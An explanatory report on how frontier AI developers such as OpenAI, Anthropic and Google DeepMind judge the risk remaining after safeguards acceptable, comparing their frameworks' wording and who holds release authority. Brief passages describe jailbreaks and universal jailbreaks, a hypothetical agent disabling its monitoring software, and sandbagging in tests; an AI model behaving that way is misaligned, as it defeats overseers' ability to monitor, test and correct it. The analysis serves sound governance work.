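# How frontier AI developers decide that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable

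## What does it mean to accept residual risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Abilities that make them useful to a vaccine researcher or a network engineer can also help someone grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that make harm from a model less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and restricting access. All of these measures sometimes fail. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains once safeguards are in place, and risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead knowing what remains.

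*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains risk as the chance of something bad happening combined with the consequences if it does. Safety engineers estimate the risk of a system first without its protections and then with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual names for these, inherent risk and residual risk. Safeguards can reduce risk so much that a very capable model available only to twenty vetted employees may carry less residual risk than a weaker one open to any paying customer.

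### Two routes to harm

A frontier developer typically publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company spells out each stage of its decision. The version described here dates from April 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to its top level for cyberattack ability.

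OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and misaligned models. A malicious user is someone who uses the model to cause harm, such as a terrorist who asks it about a failed step in making a biological weapon. A misaligned model causes harm by itself because it behaves in ways its developer and users didn't intend. For example, an AI agent might disable the software monitoring it when its user only wanted a server repaired.

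The risk from a malicious user depends heavily on uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of succeeding at the harmful task. A trained virologist who could do the work anyway gets hardly any uplift, while a beginner who would have failed alone may get a lot. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology therefore concerns novices, people with no more than a basic technical background, and the company compares the model's help with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

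To get that help, the user has to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak is a trick for doing this, such as presenting a forbidden question as part of a novel or hiding it in a code. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across most or all harmful requests in a field. It is much more useful to an attacker, because making a weapon involves many questions and an ordinary jailbreak might get answers to only a few of them.

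Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful biology requests (the figures are invented). Someone who asks once has a 1% chance of getting an answer. Someone who rewords the question 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the company closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance drops to about 5%, at least until the person opens another account. The 99% figure doesn't apply to anyone who has a universal jailbreak. So to estimate the residual risk, the developer has to consider the filter's success rate and also estimate how many people will try, how persistent they will be, how much an answer that gets through would help them, and how bad the result would be.

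Developers guard against a misaligned model with other measures, such as cutting off its internet access, limiting its permissions, or having a second AI system monitor it and call in a human. The evidence is harder to trust in this case because the model might perform differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it must plan for the possibility.

### Four judgments before a release

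Accepting residual risk involves four separate questions: whether the model has reached a capability threshold, how well the safeguards work, whether the remaining risk is within the standard, and whether the release goes ahead. A developer can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right, but they are easy to confuse, and press releases often run them together.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have specified safeguards in place. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached one with automated tests whose warning levels it sets beforehand. Where it wants more evidence, it uses expert attackers or laboratory studies. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined adversary could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability,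 since somebody may later find a better way to draw it out. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders that assesses capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. SAG bases its finding on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the process involves discretion from the start. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting Californian and European law, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

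OpenAI's staff list the plausible paths to severe harm, match safeguards to each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They might measure how much effort red-teamers (people who attack the system on the company's behalf) need to break through, or how quickly engineers fix a known jailbreak. OpenAI previously reran its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now describes as flawed. One possible reason, illustrated by the invented filter, is that a model's refusal to answer a fixed set of test questions is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker would get. The findings go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

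The residual risk must then meet the acceptance standard. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and other developers word their standards differently. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can say it is confident and recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The recorded finding on whether the safeguards are sufficient is called the safeguard determination. SAG also considers which comparable models other companies already offer, so it takes into account marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists.

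SAG makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee accepts any residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership could hold back a model that SAG had cleared as meeting the standard, for commercial reasons or out of caution. Leadership can also make this decision without SAG's participation.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved all four judgments. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two levels, and strengthened the protections. Before releasing the model, OpenAI then said that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

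A developer can set out its reasons for accepting residual risk in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation engineers already use safety cases, but for AI they are still closer to an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star". Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether the method suits such a fast-changing technology at all, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and a well-made one may reassure people more than it should.

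### Why test results do not settle what is acceptable

Deciding that a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, so people can disagree about it even when they agree on every number. Suppose OpenAI knew, from perfect measurements, that a release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll would be half a death a year. One person might weigh that against the medical research the model would speed up and support the release. Another might oppose it because they think 5,000 deaths at once are worse than 5,000 scattered ones, or because the victims never agreed to run the risk. Further tests would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what matters and who may impose a danger on whom.

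HSE made much the same point in discussing nuclear power. People near a new dam bear the danger while people farther away share the benefit, and many people dread radiation more than household electricity, which at the time killed 40 people a year in British homes. HSE held that the final judgment about whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people who have to bear it, not to experts alone, and it did not treat such feelings as errors for experts to correct.

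Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgment even in industries that use numerical limits. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer estimates the probability and compares it with the limit, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, chose the limit. It made that value judgment in advance, in public, for every manufacturer.

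Frontier AI developers mostly have not set a number for how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that companies defined their limits by what a model can do, without saying how much risk they would bear, and Ziosi and colleagues found the same two years later. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives an understandable reason. It concedes that limits on risk itself relate most directly to effects on society, but says that reliable estimates are too hard to produce for now. Without such limits, companies' frameworks remain vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerances, and many of the thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measure attached.

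Where developers do give numbers, they have to choose how much harm to treat as a concern, because no experiment could show that one threshold is correct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

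The evidence still matters. A filter that red-teamers break on every second attempt would fail any sensible standard, whatever anyone's values. OpenAI writes that its evaluations "inform" whether risks remain within acceptable levels, which seems the right verb. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) goes further and says that determining acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires inclusive public discussion. Companies currently decide this release by release, and largely among themselves.

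### Tolerable, acceptable and negligible

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguished between tolerating a risk and accepting it, which AI developers rarely do. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and keep it under review and reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty well as it is. HSE called a risk negligible if people can more or less ignore it. Its example was lightning, which has about a 1 in 10 million chance of killing any given person in Britain each year and hardly changes how anyone behaves.

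British regulators refuse some risks outright and ask for no further precautions against others. Risks in between are tolerable only once they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means that the operator must keep reducing them until the burden of further cuts would grossly outweigh the benefit. When an AI company "accepts" the residual risk of a model that could help a novice make a weapon, it is tolerating the risk in HSE's terms, since nobody involved considers the danger negligible. A tolerated risk needs continuing attention, and OpenAI recognises this by undertaking to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

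An acceptance standard also needs an acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to make the decision. Debates about AI safety often focus on the standard, but a demanding one is of little use if the person applying it badly wants to ship the product. Independence isn't enough either, because a judge can do little with a standard so vague that any product could pass. In American aviation, an outside regulator sets the limit. OpenAI writes its own standard, and its chief executive or a delegate applies it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

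### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The practice became an industry norm in May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They would develop and deploy a model further only if they assessed that residual risks would stay below that point. If no mitigation could achieve this, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

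As written, that is a limit on residual risk, but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. The text lets companies define those thresholds by model capabilities instead of estimates of risk, and most did. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly. By early 2026 twelve companies had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy. In that revision Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks below acceptable levels. It promised instead to publish regular Risk Reports that assess the overall risk and explain its reasons for going ahead.

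## How do developers' frameworks word the standard?

The Seoul commitments left each company to word its own standard for how much risk may remain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company might promise that its safeguards will be sufficient, that the risk will stay below some level, that a measurement will stay within a numerical limit, or that the benefits will justify the risk. These promises differ in what evidence a critic would need to show that the company hadn't met its own standard.

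OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but has since dropped that promise. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls for "an acceptable level" of residual risk. It also has a balancing test for publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could copy and alter once they are public. xAI has set numerical limits on how often its model answers restricted questions and how often it is dishonest. OpenAI added some numerical targets in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

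| Developer and text | Operative words | Kind of standard | What could show a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Judgment of sufficiency | A plausible route to severe harm that no safeguard covers |
| OpenAI, training safeguards (August 2026) | Aim to issue an alert "within 30 minutes" of the system surfacing a concern | Numerical proxy | Logs of later alerts |
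| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Level of risk, without a figure | A required safeguard that is missing or doesn't work |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Explain whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Weighing of risk against benefit | A large error in the estimate of either |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026), deployment | Bring residual risk "to an acceptable level" | Level of risk, without a figure | A false assumption in the safety case |
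| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, open weights | Benefits of open release "outweigh the risks" | Weighing of risk against benefit | A large error in the estimate of either |

### Sufficient safeguards

"Minimize" alone would mean that OpenAI had to reduce the risk as far as it could. Because the standard adds "sufficiently," OpenAI can stop earlier, and it doesn't say at what point.

OpenAI's staff must establish that one or more stated claims "sufficiently" address every plausible known route to severe harm, so the explanation of the standard repeats the word it should explain. For malicious users, OpenAI can claim that they couldn't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access wouldn't misuse it. For a misaligned model, it can claim, for instance, that the model can't carry out the harmful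 task alone or lacks the permissions to do damage. One claim can be enough for a given route, so OpenAI could offer a model with few refusals to a vetted vaccine laboratory and base its case on trust in the laboratory's staff.

Each claim calls for different measurements. To show that users can't extract dangerous help, OpenAI might supplement its red-teaming with a public contest with prizes for jailbreaks. For monitoring, it might measure what share of attacks the detectors catch and how quickly human reviewers respond. For trusted access, it might check whether a banned user can return with new accounts. Staff must set targets, which OpenAI calls efficacy thresholds, but the framework gives no figures for them. OpenAI also warns readers not to treat its examples as a "definitive checklist".

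Suppose the target for a filter is that skilled red-teamers should need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and a team finds one in six hours (the figures are invented). The filter has missed its target, but OpenAI could still conclude that the risk is sufficiently minimised, because its monitoring would catch anyone who used the jailbreak for long. An outsider who proves that a filter is broken has therefore not proved that OpenAI has fallen below its standard. A stronger case would be a plausible route to mass harm that none of OpenAI's safeguards covers, or evidence that all the safeguards on one route fail together.

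OpenAI uses the same two words for both of its capability levels, High and Critical, although a Critical model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The levels differ mainly in when the test applies. A High model must pass before deployment, while a Critical model must also have sufficient safeguards during development. All of the framework's worked examples of safeguards and measurements are for High. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

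OpenAI was still applying the framework by name when it placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in its August post that it needed a broader approach and now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. Like "sufficiently", "stronger" doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

### An acceptable level of risk

Google DeepMind says that a model's risk must not exceed a certain level but doesn't specify that level. The company sorts dangerous abilities into two grades. A model at a Critical Capability Level could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model at a Tracked Capability Level, a grade added in April 2026, could contribute to harm that is significant but not severe. If testing shows that a model has reached neither level, the company deems its risk acceptable and doesn't require an assessment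 of the remaining risk. So if the tests understate a model's abilities, the company may skip the assessment that might have revealed the error.

For a model that could help with misuse, Google DeepMind will deem the residual risk acceptable if it assesses that safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". This wording is circular, so the standard depends mostly on the considerations listed after it. These include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have tried this sort of misuse before, and what other public models can do. A trial with fifty known testers might therefore meet the standard even if a worldwide launch of the same model would not. The company doesn't apply the misuse test to use inside Google, because it judges that background checks and access restrictions deal with the danger from its own staff.

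The company says it measures how much the proposed deployment would increase the likelihood of harm. Developers have chosen different baselines for the increases in their capability thresholds. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline in its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous because it already includes some AI help. Two companies could therefore both call an increase "acceptable" but mean quite different amounts of danger.

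Google DeepMind also considers the downsides of safeguards. It calls proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient, and speaks of "balancing safety with innovation". It applies this idea to preventing theft of model weights. For models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals but not the highest levels of security, because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks the extra security probably wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm.

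Google can fall short of a recommended security level without breaching its framework. It can instead judge either that its security is adequate for other reasons, such as matching what others apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

A safety case gives critics more to check than the word "acceptable" does. Google DeepMind requires one, which it calls an "assessable argument", for any model at a Critical Capability Level. For example, if the argument assumes that few people will try to build a weapon with the model, and monitoring after launch finds thousands of attempts, the argument fails however "acceptable" is defined. But critics would need to see the safety case to check it, and the framework includes no commitment to publish safety cases.

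### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic's old policy also used the word "acceptable", but tied it to more definite requirements. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. It then listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the model's weights had to be highly protected against theft by non-state attackers.

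Anthropic said it had weighed risks and benefits while developing these requirements. Once they were in place, a model over the threshold needed the safeguards however useful it was. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had crossed it. A critic could test much of this. For example, a universal jailbreak that kept working for weeks would be good evidence that the protections didn't withstand persistent misuse, whatever level of risk Anthropic thought acceptable.

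The scheme was less definite for more capable models. For models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections, which it hadn't yet described. For models able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, it required an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. That requirement again depended almost entirely on what "acceptable" meant.

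Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard is in the industry recommendations. For the basic biological threat, a developer "should make a strong argument" that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, and it won't commit to following all the recommendations on its own. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

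Version 3.4 keeps this structure. The Risk Reports that Anthropic promised in February cover its public models and some internal ones and come out every three to six months. For each threat, a report must analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards. It must also explain "whether, and if so why" the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

This is the closest the current policy comes to an acceptance standard, and it is worded as a duty to explain. Anthropic writes that it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs, but the policy has no general rule against releasing a model whose costs exceed its benefits. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, and it makes firmer promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

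Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, a situation in which parties acting alone can't get the result they all want. The risk to society depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous or which safeguards would be needed, and that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

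The lists' rigidity is a good reason to replace them with a requirement for a strong argument. Anthropic could have done that and still kept the limit on risk, by promising to make that argument before every release and leaving the method open. Only the point about competitors explains why the company stopped promising to keep its own models' risk below an acceptable level whatever others did.

Weighing benefits against risks can change which models a company releases. Suppose a model will probably cause one death a year and prevent ten, and a more powerful successor will probably cause 100 and prevent 2,000 (again, the figures are invented). The successor has the larger net benefit, but a limit of 50 expected deaths a year would block it. With no limit, the acceptable risk can grow as fast as the benefits do. Weighing can also be stricter than a limit, since a novelty app that adds a tiny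 risk could stay under the limit but still be rejected because its benefits are too small to justify that risk.

Anthropic's policy doesn't say how much benefit is needed to justify a given chance of catastrophe. A critic who thinks the company struck the wrong balance would therefore have to dispute its estimates, for example by arguing that it counted cures researchers would have found anyway, or assumed that a safeguard worked better than it did. Even then, the company could reply that the benefits still outweigh the risks, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution to the world's total risk is small. Readers who think no benefit could justify such a risk would at least learn that the company is taking it.

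### Numerical limits

A number is more precise than a vague phrase, but the number people most want, the probability of a catastrophe, is almost impossible to check against experience. Suppose a company promised that the chance of a mass-casualty attack using its model was below 1 in 1,000 a year. One year without an attack would prove very little, because it would take about 3,000 such years to support the claim with 95% confidence (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Companies that want a number they can measure therefore use a numerical proxy, which is a different quantity that they hope rises and falls with the risk.

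xAI's limits on answers to restricted questions and on dishonesty are proxies of this kind. So are the targets in OpenAI's August post, which apply to a system that watches models during training. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing worrying activity. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise the company expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers works in a similar way without a figure, because a tester could run the same attacks against both.

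If someone repeats the test or reads the logs and finds a result over the limit, that is fairly clear evidence of a breach. People will still argue about sampling and marking, but those arguments are much narrower than one about whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

Passing is less informative. Suppose a company allows its model to answer up to 5% of 1,000 restricted biology questions, and the model passes by answering only 30, or 3%. The model is still dangerous if those 30 questions cover the hard steps in growing a pathogen and the 970 it refused cover facts in any university textbook. Another model that answered only 80 of the textbook questions would fail, even though it would be much safer. The developer also usually chooses the questions and can train the model to refuse that kind specifically. A dishonesty score is also less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested.

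Proxies work best as one part of the evidence. A poor score is a good reason to pause and investigate, but even when the score is good, someone still has to judge how closely the test resembles the danger.

### Can outsiders test the standard?

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 revision, calls OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague". It objects that the requirement to sufficiently minimise the risk "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level"; that is, every safe release meets it by definition, so it can't be used to tell which releases are safe. The shorter notes in the copy of the post on another site call some of the proposed safeguards promising, but the level of assurance that would suffice "very unclear".

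OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. That description is partly fair, because the framework sets out which claims the company must support and gives examples of how to test them, so a reader can spot a missing piece of evidence. But AI Lab Watch is right that a reader with all the evidence couldn't work out whether it was enough.

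Google DeepMind's framework has drawn a related complaint. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower grade of capability and the tighter security, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders may not see the evidence, and if they do, they don't know how much risk the company accepts.

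Anthropic has partly removed the first obstacle. Under version 3.4 of its policy, if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must give outside reviewers an almost unredacted copy. The reviewers publish their view of the report's reasoning and may disagree with its conclusions. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed the policy. That check covers procedure, not whether the risk was acceptable, so a company could get a perfect result after a badly mistaken release.

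The companies usually defend their wording by saying that the science can't yet support a more exact standard. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the field is young. OpenAI says it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexities emerge at each level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum made the same point about estimates of risk.

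Anthropic's experience with one number supports them. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Anthropic now compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and considers whether automation is a plausible cause of any doubling. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold covers only what a model can do, which a developer can study in-house. Residual risk is harder to quantify because it also depends on which outsiders might misuse the model and how skilled they are.

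Uncertainty on that scale would make a simple limit hard to apply. If a company's best estimate of the annual chance of catastrophe runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the company can't tell whether the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. It could adopt a rule for such cases, like always using the top of the range. But it would then hold back some safe models, depriving people of their benefits, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to narrow the range.

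So the defence is a good answer to demands for a precise probability for every release, but a weaker one to the complaint that companies won't say how much risk they are prepared to impose, which is largely a value judgment. A company could say that it would never knowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing thousands of people, even if it couldn't measure smaller chances. People could then argue whether that limit was too high.

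Companies could also publish more of the numbers they already use. OpenAI wouldn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to publish its efficacy thresholds before testing begins. Outsiders could then see whether a safeguard had missed its threshold or whether someone had changed the threshold afterwards. Some figures might help attackers, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact details for safety, but an independent reviewer could hold those in confidence. Anthropic warns that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

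## Who may accept the risk?

For now, developers' own leaders decide whether the case for releasing a model is good enough. Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, responsible for "accepting any residual risks". OpenAI doesn't specify who can be a designee, so the chief executive could hand the decision to the head of safety or to an executive whose main job is selling the product.

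### Advice at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. As Appendix B is worded, the chair could recommend deployment even if every other member thought the model's safeguards were too weak.

Leadership can also decide without SAG, because OpenAI didn't want the group to be able to "filibuster". This is partly reasonable, since SAG could otherwise block a release by never finishing its review. But the same rule lets a chief executive in a hurry skip the review.

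SAG makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and in unclear cases it determines whether the framework covers a model at all. If SAG decides that it doesn't, nobody has to assess that model's residual risk under the framework. OpenAI documents SAG's reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendation, so staff could find out if the chief executive had overruled the group. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for a major deployment but not SAG's advice.

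OpenAI created SAG in the first version of the framework, the December 2023 "beta". According to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, that version also set up a dedicated preparedness team and limited deployment and development by level of risk. The chief executive already made the decisions, and the board could already reverse them, but OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the scores and asked instead whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's own staff gave the scores, so the old limit was weaker than it looks. Still, a chief executive who wanted to release a model rated "high" would have had to get the score changed or openly break the rule. Now the chief executive only has to judge that the safeguards are sufficient.

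### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the chief executive. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Appendix B, published two months later, describes narrower powers. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision.

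The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The change had to satisfy the California Attorney General, whose *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the corporation, and it has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release and the chief executive has found that the model meets the framework's standard.

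On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The clause doesn't mention managers, so it is less clear whether the restriction applies to the chief executive's own go/no-go decision. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This makes the authority harder to weaken quietly than a company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite at any time.

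Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the four-member committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. According to SecurityWeek's report on the same interview, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release.

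Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring. He said that the committee's requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, but it would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and what changed as a result.

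There are also reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but as of September 2026 every other member of that board also sat on the corporation's. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but after ten months it hadn't named one. The two directors it had added to both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the corporation. OpenAI may have good explanations for some of this that it hasn't published. But four part-time directors who rely on management for information will struggle to challenge a technical claim that management wants them to believe.

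OpenAI hasn't updated Appendix B to match the agreement. The appendix still refers to a single board and doesn't mention that the committee can halt a release by itself. OpenAI has also given the board of its Irish subsidiary an oversight role for European purposes.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and deployment can go ahead. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model, so the officer also approves individual decisions between reports.

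Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person is willing to refuse. Anthropic doesn't require its officer to be free of commercial duties, and its policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is closer to a senior adviser if the chief executive can settle a disagreement. The policy has them make "the ultimate determination" together, which better fits the reading that both must agree.

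Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Both the board and the Trust must give approval only when a Risk Report relies heavily on the models' marginal risk being low.

The Trust gained some powers in version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The power over reviewers is useful because a company that chooses its own reviewers will be tempted to choose lenient ones. Under the current version, if a report covers a model that can automate AI research, the Trust can also trigger the compulsory external review by declaring that the public copy leaves out too much.

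None of this gives the Trust the power OpenAI's committee has to stop an ordinary release. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, by which time the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision. The Trust's main power under the policy is to expose a bad decision. A harsh review could embarrass the company into changing course, and trustees who lost confidence in management could also use their influence over the board.

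Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks that five other developers published in 2025 give less detail about who decides. Companies revise these policies often, so some of the arrangements may have changed.

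Under the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind would make a model with a critical capability generally available only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The company named three internal councils that might take on this oversight role, but did not assign each kind of decision to a particular council.

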